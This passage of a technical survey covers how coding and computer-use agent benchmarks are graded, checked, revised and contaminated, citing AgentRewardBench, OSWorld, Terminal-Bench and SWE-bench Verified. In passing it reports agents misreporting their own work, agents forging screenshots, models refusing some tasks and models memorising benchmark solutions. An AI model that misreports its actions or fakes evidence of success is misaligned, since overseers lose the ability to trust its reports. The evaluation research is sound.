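The choice of grader also affected how many faults the audit found. On the 104 shared trajectories, Claude judged 7.7% of the failure verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each judged 13.5% wrong, and the other human group judged 20.2% wrong. Even the two graders with the same rate labelled at least 19 trajectories differently. The audit's published interval for wrong verdicts, 10.4% to 22.0%, accounts for sampling error but not for this disagreement between graders.

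Graders also need enough evidence. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from the trajectories and left the text, GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude changed 13. The number of cases where GPT-5.5 found that a checker had rejected correct work fell from 14 to 8, and Claude's count fell from 10 to 6. Agreement between the two models fell from 0.71 to 0.60.

### Model judges and rule-based checkers

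Two collections of human-labelled trajectories test graders directly. Both use as a main measure precision, the share of the trajectories a grader passes that really succeeded. Both also report a secondary measure, recall (also called sensitivity), which is the share of real successes that the grader passes.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories from four models on five web benchmarks. An expert from a team of six labelled each one for success, harmful side effects and pointless repetition. A second annotator relabelled GPT-4o's WebArena trajectories and agreed with the first on success 89.3% of the time. The experts put GPT-4o's success rate at about 42%. If both annotators passed that share of the trajectories, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.78.

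The Youtu-Agent Team's *CUARewardBench* (2025) covers desktop work. It contains 272 OSWorld trajectories from seven agents, about half of them successful, and labels for 346 individual steps. It leaves out tasks that none or nearly all of the agents solved.

| Grader | Labelled set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rule-based checkers | AgentRewardBench | 83.8% | 55.9% |
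| GPT-4o, the most precise judge | AgentRewardBench | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| GLM-4.5V with a strict prompt | CUARewardBench | 82.9% | 77.0% |
| GLM-4.5V with a lenient prompt | CUARewardBench | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| Three judgments that must all agree | CUARewardBench | 89.8% | 56.8% |

Precision depends partly on how many trajectories succeeded, so the two sets are not directly comparable. In AgentRewardBench, the checkers missed almost half of the real successes, while about 30% of the trajectories that the best judge passed were failures.

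Judges often went wrong by accepting an agent's own account of what it had done. One task was to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. In another case, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge reported a purchase.

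The last row of the table shows the gain from letting judges abstain. The method combines two prompts for GLM-4.5V with a third judgment from another model and gives a verdict only when all three agree. The published figures imply that it reached no verdict on 94 of the 272 trajectories, about 35%. The method is a good way to decide which runs a person should look at, but it can't score the whole suite on its own.

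### Later results with a stronger model

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, tested whether a newer model would fix the problem. They replaced the models in two existing judges for web tasks, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, with GPT-5.2. They also built their own judge, the Universal Verifier, which writes a rubric before seeing what the agent did, finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion, and then scores the run against the rubric. The table gives the results on 140 runs labelled by experts.

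| Judge | Model | Failures it passed | Successes it failed | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

The newer model mainly made the old judges stricter. They passed far fewer failed attempts but rejected many more successful ones, and WebJudge's kappa fell. The Universal Verifier's design made a larger difference than the newer model did.

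The figures in this table probably overstate the grader's accuracy, because Rosset and colleagues used the same 140 trajectories while developing it. A separate set of 106, labelled by outside annotators, is a fairer test. On that set, the grader agreed with the annotators (kappa 0.58) about as well as they agreed with one another (0.53 to 0.57). It passed 8% of the failures and rejected 31% of the successes. With those error rates, an agent that completes half of its tasks would score 38.5%. All the trajectories in both sets came from one small agent, Fara-7B, so the rates may not apply to stronger agents.

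Human labels can also be wrong. An expert on Rosset's team reviewed 30 AgentRewardBench trajectories that the original annotators had labelled as successes, and rejected eight. In one of those eight, the agent had to open an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one showing a phone's screen. Podivilov and colleagues argue that people are unreliable graders of long coding trajectories, because reading them against a rubric of several pages is exhausting. Their evidence is only a few small, informal experiments.

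Outside annotators in Rosset's study graded first without the Universal Verifier's reasoning and then with it. After seeing it, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on success, nearly always from pass to fail. Some of these changes were clearly corrections. For example, one annotator had passed an agent that set all the right filters for the cheapest used Porsche 911, then noticed from the verifier's explanation that a cheaper car was still on the list. But people may also defer to a confident explanation, so labels meant to test a model judge should come from people who haven't seen its verdict.

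### Rubrics for long tasks

Judging a whole task as pass or fail gets harder as the task gets longer, because the judge has to keep more requirements in mind at once. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) splits 200 long web tasks into 1,225 rubric items, about six per task. A Gemini model judges each item separately, and an agent passes a task only if it satisfies every item.

Human graders labelled 120 trajectories from Claude Opus 4.6. A model judge that used a rubric had a kappa with them of 0.788 on single rubric items and 0.849 on whole tasks, compared with 0.508 for a judge that gave one verdict on the entire trajectory. Part of that advantage arises because the human graders marked the same rubric items as the rubric judge, while the other judge had to decide for itself what success meant. The high kappa therefore shows that the rubric judge applies the rubric much as people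 do, but not that the rubric describes the task well.

Changing the grading method also changed the ranking. According to the rubric judge, GPT-5.4 completed 33.5% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 31.0%. With the single-verdict judge, the figures were 21.5% for GPT-5.4 and 25.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Rosset and colleagues found that poor rubrics were a major source of error, and estimated that better rubric design accounted for about half of their improvement in kappa. One task was to find a concert in Nashville and then some songs by its performers. An early rubric failed a successful run because it deducted points for omitting a ticket price and web links, which the user had never requested.

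*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that investigates more actively. The benchmark's 114 tasks combine work in desktop programs with commands and code. The judge, an agent based on GPT-5.5, opens the files the tested agent produced, reads that agent's trajectory and checks each requirement. It also looks for nine kinds of cheating, such as drawing a fake screenshot, and any clear case reduces the task's score to zero.

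Li and colleagues then regraded the same runs with a judge that was given only the finished files and didn't check for cheating. GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of the tasks under that judge and 33.3% under the full one. The 20-point gap arose both because the full judge had more evidence and because it applied a stricter definition of success, under which a forged screenshot cancels credit for everything else.

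To support the judge's verdicts, the paper reports that a co-author spot-checked every one against the trajectory. This is weaker evidence than agreement with independent labels like those in *Odysseys*, because the co-author already knew the verdicts.

### Correcting a score with human labels

If people label a sample of trajectories, a tester can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and use them to correct its score:

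corrected score = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, an observed success rate of 60% is corrected to 0.55 / 0.85 = 64.7%. Neither kappa alone nor F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall, is enough for this correction, because neither distinguishes the two kinds of error. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compares two judges whose F1 scores did not clearly differ, although one wrongly rejected about 45 more criteria than the other each time it graded the test set.

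The correction is only as good as the estimates of the two rates. If t is the corrected score,

variance of t ≈ (variance of observed score + t² × variance of sensitivity + (1 − t)² × variance of specificity) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

The table applies this to the example, with 369 tasks run once each and a labelled sample that is half successes and half failures.

| Labelled trajectories | 95% margin of the corrected score |
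|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.3 points |
| 100 | ±9.0 |
| 200 | ±7.6 |
| 400 | ±6.8 |
| Unlimited | ±5.9 |

The uncorrected score has a margin of error of ±5.0 points but is 4.7 points too low. In this example, correcting it with fewer than about 60 labels would typically make the score less accurate, because the uncertainty the correction adds outweighs the error it removes.

*Odysseys* shows the same problem with real data. Its published figures imply that the judge passed 97% of the successes in the labelled sample and failed about 87% of the failures. Correcting for those error rates would lower Claude Opus 4.6's score from 44.5% to about 38%. But the sample contained only about 55 failures, so the 95% interval for the 87% figure runs from 76% to 94%. That uncertainty alone would allow a corrected score from 28% to 42%. The labelled tasks also seem to have been easier than the rest, since the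 judge passed about 58% of them.

Labels for one agent's runs may not be enough to correct a model judge's scores for another agent. Rosset and colleagues regraded runs on the web benchmark Online-Mind2Web with the Universal Verifier, whose verdicts they treated as correct. The benchmark's own judge had passed 23% of Fara-7B's failures but 49% of GPT-5's. A stronger agent's failures probably look more like successes, so a correction based on weak agents would leave the strong agent's score too high.

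A tester can avoid this by labelling a random sample of the tested agent's own runs. For each labelled run, the tester counts a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, then subtracts the judge's verdict from the human one. The tester then adds the average difference to the judged score. In the example with 369 tasks, 100 labels would give a margin of about ±6.8 points instead of ±9.0. However, every new agent needs new labels.

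### Judges that favour some agents or change their verdicts

A judge that is equally generous to every agent doesn't change their ranking, but real judges are more generous to some agents than to others. Lù and colleagues compared three sets of success rates on WebArena.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
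| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The GPT-4o judge overrated GPT-4o by about 8 points and Qwen by 19, so it did not show the preference for its own work that people often worry about. The difference was enough to put Qwen ahead of GPT-4o, whereas the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. The rule-based checkers also put Qwen ahead, which shows that two automatic graders can agree on a wrong ranking.

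One comparison can't rule out self-preference in other judges. In *WeaveBench*, GPT-5.5 is both the judge and one of the tested models. It gave itself 33.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 35.1% in the same harness, but without independent labels nobody can tell whether the true gap was larger. Testers can check for self-preference by regrading some runs with a model from another developer. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare administration, does this for three agent configurations. It also compares its Claude judge with people, but only on nine trajectories, too few to detect anything but a very large bias.

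Judges can also return different verdicts on the same work. Across repeated runs with identical prompts, the Universal Verifier's kappa with people ranged from 0.64 to 0.71. A developer who ran each of several prompts only once could easily mistake a change of that size for an improvement. In *CUARewardBench*, recall fell from 77.0% to 65.5% when a trajectory had to pass two runs of the same GLM-4.5V judge instead of one, so the second run rejected many successful trajectories that the first had passed.

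*CHI-Bench* takes three votes on each rubric item and uses the majority. Voting reduces random variation between judgments, but if a judge misreads a screenshot the same way every time, all three votes will be wrong.

### When a judge is better than a script

Scripts make serious mistakes too. On WebArena, the rule-based checkers' success rates differed from the experts' by an average of 12 points, and the GPT-4o judge's by 10. The judge's advantage is slight, and a fixed script at least gives the same verdict whenever the final state is the same. Calibration alone doesn't favour the judge either, because testers can use human labels to correct the scores from both methods.

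A judge is better than a script at grading answers that can be correctly worded in many ways. WebArena's checker rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it accepted only the park's name. A script is better at checking facts that never appear on the screen. In one *CUARewardBench* task, the agent had to compress an image to less than 600 kilobytes. The screenshots never showed the file's size, so the judge couldn't confirm the result, but a script could read the size directly.

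Some suites combine programmed checks with a judge. In *CHI-Bench*, an item passes only if both accept it. This protects against a judge that passes incorrect work, but it also makes correct work more likely to be rejected. If each grader accepts 90% of correct work and their errors are unrelated, both accept only 81% of it. Requiring both therefore suits tasks where a false success would be harmful, such as an approval for medical treatment. For a task with many good answers, a script can check the exact facts and the judge can assess the rest.

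## Checking a suite before release and revising it afterwards

Builders could have found many of the faults that audits find in published suites before releasing those suites. They can test a task and its checker without running an expensive model, and a few simple checks catch different kinds of fault.

### Checks on each task

Checking a suite usually starts with a reference solution, a known correct solution that a script can replay in a fresh environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends writing one for every task to prove that the task is solvable and that the checker can accept correct work. For the verified part of *TerminalWorld* (2026), a set of 1,530 command-line tasks, four of its authors built each container, ran the reference solution step by step, and repaired the container where necessary.

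A reference solution that works on the builder's machines can still fail on someone else's. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on a tool for generating checkers, reports replaying the 66 reference solutions of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Half did not pass: 22 failed their own tests, ten produced no verdict, and one had an environment that could not be built. Some of the tasks may not be broken, since those machines may have differed from the official ones in memory or network access. But an agent tested on the same machines could have lost points on those tasks even if its work was correct. Testers should therefore also replay the solutions on their own machines. Epoch AI, for example, uses only the 484 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that it has validated on its infrastructure.

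The next check is to run an agent that does nothing, which should fail every task. In τ²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, such an agent still passed 23 airline tasks by leaving the booking data unchanged. One remedy is to require the agent to tell the customer why it cannot make a requested change.

The builder then tries the checker on work that is nearly right but still wrong. *Veritas* describes making these near-misses by altering the reference solution, for example by deleting one line or cutting the script short. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered solutions. Fifteen of those had the same effect as the original, so accepting them was correct, and at most 29 were false positives.

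The checker also needs to be tested on correct work that looks different from the reference, such as a file made by another method or a number rounded differently. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, a checker that expected 96.124991… rejected 96.12. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, then 95% after Anthropic fixed such faults and used a less restrictive harness.

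A second person should then solve the task from the instruction alone, because the author already knows what the instruction was supposed to mean. Anthropic's standard is that two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on a result and could pass the task themselves. A second solver can expose mismatches like one that the testing organisation METR found in its own tasks, where the instructions asked agents to reach a certain score but the checker required them to exceed it. Models that stopped at the stated goal failed.

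Some tasks remain flaky after repair, and the builder should set them aside. The builder should identify them by replaying the reference solution or applying a written rule, because dropping tasks after seeing which agents failed them can change the ranking, even unintentionally. *cua-speedrun* uses a written rule for OSWorld, excluding tasks that require a live public website. Three reviewers separately classified all 369 tasks, disagreeing on only seven, and the 295 that all three accepted stayed in.

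### How many clean replays are enough

One successful replay shows that a task can work, but not that it works every time. If the environment or checker wrongly fails a share f of correct attempts, the chance that n replays all pass is (1 − f)^n. To rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when f is 0.05:

0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4.

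The builder therefore needs 59 replays without a failure.

| Replays, all successful | Chance of missing a 5% failure rate | Failure rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% and above |
| 5 | 77% | 45% and above |
| 10 | 60% | 26% and above |
| 20 | 36% | 14% and above |
| 59 | 5% | 5% and above |

Replaying each of OSWorld's 369 tasks 59 times would require 21,771 replays. The replays don't need a model, so if each took two minutes, 50 machines could finish them in about 15 hours.

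A builder who cares only about the overall score needs fewer replays. If five replays of each of the 369 tasks all succeed, the average failure rate across the suite is almost certainly below 0.2%, although one or two tasks could still be flaky. A sensible compromise is to replay every task five or ten times and reserve the 59 replays for tasks with a slow program, a network connection or a checker that depends on timing.

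These replays test only the reference solution's path. An agent that works more slowly or opens another program may meet a failure that the script never triggers.

### How OSWorld 2.0's builders checked it

OSWorld 2.0 relied heavily on human review and trial runs. Yuan and colleagues report that a small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the 108 tasks, and that a second annotator reviewed each proposal for feasibility and ambiguity. They also tried having a language model propose tasks, but its proposals often combined unrelated operations or did not account for other valid solutions.

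Each finished task went through three stages of checks. First, a coding agent wrote tests of the scoring rules and expected solutions. Two people then independently completed the task and checked whether the instruction was sufficient and the checkpoints covered the main work. At the median of 1.6 hours per task, this second stage alone comes to roughly 350 hours. Finally, several leading agents attempted the task, and their trajectories included solutions that the task's author had not expected.

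The builders looked for checkers that would pass wrong results or fail correct ones. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the checker inspects only the places along it, a driving route would pass. To avoid failing correct results, they made some checks more tolerant of harmless differences in format. When a checker could not accept every good result, they made the instruction more specific or removed the task. Model judges account for 11.5% of the total score, and the builders accepted a judge's prompt only if the judge correctly graded labelled examples with it, including wrong results that looked right.

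Even so, the builders changed some tasks and grading within two months of the release.

### What a revision does to older scores

Repairs alone can raise scores, so results from before and after a revision are not directly comparable. When XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified, it asked testers to compare their results only with others from the new version.

Rerunning the older agents on the new version solves the problem if their models are still available. Otherwise, a tester can compare old and new agents on the tasks that did not change, though this leaves a smaller sample.

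Some revisions don't require new runs. Terminal-Bench adopted a three-part numbering system with version 4.0 in August 2026, so testers can tell from the version number what to do with existing results.

| Part of the version number that increases | Kind of change | Treatment of old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0.0 to 4.0.0) | New tasks, instructions, data, tools or resource limits | Run the agents again |
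| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | Stricter or more tolerant checkers, adjusted model judges | Regrade the saved runs |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation, unreliable reference solutions, fixed versions of outside software | Keep the scores |

Regrading is possible only if testers have saved what the checker needs. For Terminal-Bench, that can mean the final files or the whole container, since a trajectory may not contain enough information to rebuild them. In the third category, pinning the version of an outside package keeps old scores comparable only if that version behaves as the package did when the earlier agents ran.

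Version 4.0 required new runs because it changed both the task list and the resource limits. The maintainers fixed 19 tasks and removed eight: two that were saturated, two that models refused to do, two with published solutions, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. They count a task as saturated when every model class in every family of the latest generation solves it five times out of five.

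Removing saturated tasks, which every agent passes, lowers scores without changing the comparison between agents. If an agent passes 40 of 68 tasks and the maintainers remove two saturated ones, its score drops from 58.8% to 57.6%. A rival loses the same two passes, so the gap between them is the same number of tasks and the paired test gives the same result. Testers also no longer pay to run tasks that cannot separate the agents.

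### How few tasks separate the leading agents

Saturation reduces the number of tasks that can distinguish agents long before any agent reaches 100%. Two agents that each score about 90% on 369 tasks fail about 37 each. If 5% of the tasks are unsolvable, both agents fail the same 18, so their ranking depends on at most 38 tasks that one solves and the other doesn't. There are usually fewer, because some solvable tasks are hard for both. Even with 38, one agent would have to solve at least 26 of them and the other at most 12, a gap of 3.8 percentage points, for the difference to be statistically significant.

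Tasks that every agent fails are just as uninformative. When OSWorld 2.0 appeared, none of the models that Yuan and colleagues compared by task length completed a task expected to take a person more than 163 minutes. Partial credit can still distinguish between agents on such tasks, and the tasks may become informative as agents improve.

A suite that leading agents have saturated can still separate weaker agents, and developers can use it to check that an update has not broken anything. Anthropic suggests moving tasks with high pass rates into a regression suite for this purpose. Builders need harder tasks to measure progress among the leading agents. Dong and colleagues describe AndroidWorld as saturated for specialised agents on simpler tasks within one app, and point to MobileWorld as a harder replacement. MobileWorld has 201 tasks, which take 27.8 steps on average.

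### Choosing a smaller set of tasks

If only some tasks separate agents, a tester could save money by running just those. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, offers a way to find them. It gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty and a discrimination, a, which measures how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. A common version of the model is

chance of passing p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

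information from a task = a² × p × (1 − p).

Information measures how much a result narrows the estimate of ability, and it is greatest when the agent has an even chance of passing. If tasks have equal discrimination, one that the agent has a 50% chance of passing provides as much information as about 13 that it has a 98% chance of passing. A suite's total information can be less than the sum over its tasks. *Enough is enough*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that information adds up only if ability is the sole reason why results on different tasks are correlated. Tasks that share an application don't meet this condition.

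tinyBenchmarks, from 2024, was an early application to language models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes how it works. The method fits such a statistical model to past results, groups similar questions, and chooses a representative question from each group. It then uses a new language model's answers to these questions to estimate that model's ability and predict its results on the rest.

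Agent suites have fewer tasks and fewer past agents, which makes the model harder to fit. Stanford's AIMS Lab fitted a simple version to OSWorld 2.0 using eight agents. One of them had the same result on every task, so its ability had no finite estimate.

*cua-speedrun* compares several ways of choosing 32 of 295 OSWorld tasks. In each trial, the researchers chose tasks using eight agents and predicted a ninth agent's score on all 295.

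| Method of choosing 32 tasks | Average error in the predicted score |
|---|---|
| Based on item response theory | 8.08 points |
| At random | 5.95 |
| At random, balanced by difficulty | 5.08 |
| Matching the pattern of past agents' results | 4.42 |

The last method, which they adopted, picks tasks whose mix of passes and failures resembles that of the whole suite. With 50 tasks, it ranked the nine agents almost as the full suite did and estimated the partial-credit score with an average error of 2.16 points. The low error was probably luck, because it was 4.36 points with 49 tasks and 4.21 with 51. On OSWorld 2.0, the same method needed 52 of 63 tasks to keep the ranking, so it removed only 11 tasks.

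*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes a simpler rule of keeping only the tasks that past agents passed in 30% to 70% of attempts. On seven agent benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking of agents, with average rank correlations above 0.9. The advantage over random selection varied by benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, 39 tasks chosen by the rule gave a correlation of 0.980, the same as the average for 39 random tasks. On CORE-Bench, 14 tasks chosen by the rule gave 0.901, compared with an average of 0.780 for 14 random tasks. Keeping only the hardest tasks worked badly because nearly every agent failed them.

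Another approach is to choose tasks during the test, each time giving the agent the task that would be most informative given its results so far. On SWE-bench Verified, *Agent psychometrics* (2026) found this adaptive method most useful when the agent attempted very few tasks. By about 40 tasks, random selection did about as well. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) reports that choosing purely for information tends to select similar, overly hard tasks and makes predictions of the full score worse.

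### Why past agents can mislead

All of these methods except random sampling assume that new agents will resemble old ones. Suppose that every past agent failed the same 60 of 369 tasks, so the tester drops those 60. If a new agent solves 30 of them, they add 8.1 points to its score on the full suite but don't affect its score on the subset.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks for language models. Taking a random sample and fitting a regression to predict the missing results beat most of the more elaborate methods. Accuracy dropped markedly when the new models were stronger than those used for fitting, which is the case testers most want to measure, and few methods then beat the plain average of a random sample.

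The 50-task OSWorld subset may already have this problem. Its builders chose it using nine agents that did not include GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and medium effort all scored 91.6% on it. They might also be close on the full suite, but the subset cannot show differences on the other 245 tasks.

A selected subset of tasks is reasonable for frequent tests of small changes to one agent. A new generation of models needs the full suite, or at least a random sample with an accurately stated margin of error. Ndzomga likewise recommends a full run after a large jump in ability, and reporting only ranks from the subset.

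### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

Checking a suite carefully before release doesn't prevent it from becoming training material afterwards. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, then kept 500. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

The first was faulty grading. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. One task required a new function to be called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the instruction. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour missing from the instruction, such as fixes for two other bugs that the original programmer had resolved at the same time. Because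 OpenAI chose tasks that o3 struggled with, the 59.4% does not apply to the whole suite. The 82 tasks found faulty are 16.4% of its 500.

The second reason was contamination, meaning that the tasks or their solutions had been in the models' training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks or fixes. Gemini, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the exact pattern for validating usernames and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have leaked them, so for the strongest cases a second model checked that it had not revealed too much.

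These tests prove that the models remembered some tasks, but they don't measure how much memory raised the scores. The two problems are also connected, because a model that remembers the original fix can satisfy a requirement that the instruction omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter from a later version of Django. The task's tests required that parameter, but the instruction did not explicitly ask for it.

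Later scores also support this. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6% on the full 500. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, so if that score covers all 500 tasks, it passed at least about 60 of the faulty ones. Either memory or good guesses could explain this, as on SWE-Bench Pro.

### Public, hidden and renewed suites

OpenAI concluded that the field needs more benchmarks with privately written tasks. Keeping tasks hidden makes training on them less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from finding faults in them. The repairs to OSWorld and Terminal-Bench 2.0 depended on public access to their tasks.

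In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail with its review results, unstated requirements and checks for leaks. He applies this to companies' internal benchmarks too. For example, OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its internal Expert-SWE test without describing how it chose or checked the tasks. He also criticises OpenAI for not publishing its verdicts on individual SWE-bench tasks. Without those verdicts, other testers cannot simply drop the faulty tasks and recalculate their scores.

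A benchmark can keep its tasks public and continually replace those that leak or become too easy, as Terminal-Bench does. New tasks are harder to memorise, but each needs the same checks as the original tasks and may introduce faults. Frequent changes also make long-term trends harder to follow unless each version keeps enough old tasks to link its scores to those of earlier versions.

A public suite with numbered versions and regular new tasks seems the best default for comparing current agents, because faults have often gone undetected and outsiders can help find them. A hidden set of tasks written by the same process is a useful addition. If an agent does much better on the public tasks than on the hidden ones, contamination is a likely explanation.

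The hidden set has to be fairly large for this comparison to work. With a success rate of about 80%, 369 public tasks and 100 hidden ones, the standard error of the difference is √(0.16/369 + 0.16/100), or 4.5 points. The test would reliably detect an advantage on the public tasks only if it were at least about 13 points. With 369 hidden tasks, it could detect an advantage of about 8 points.
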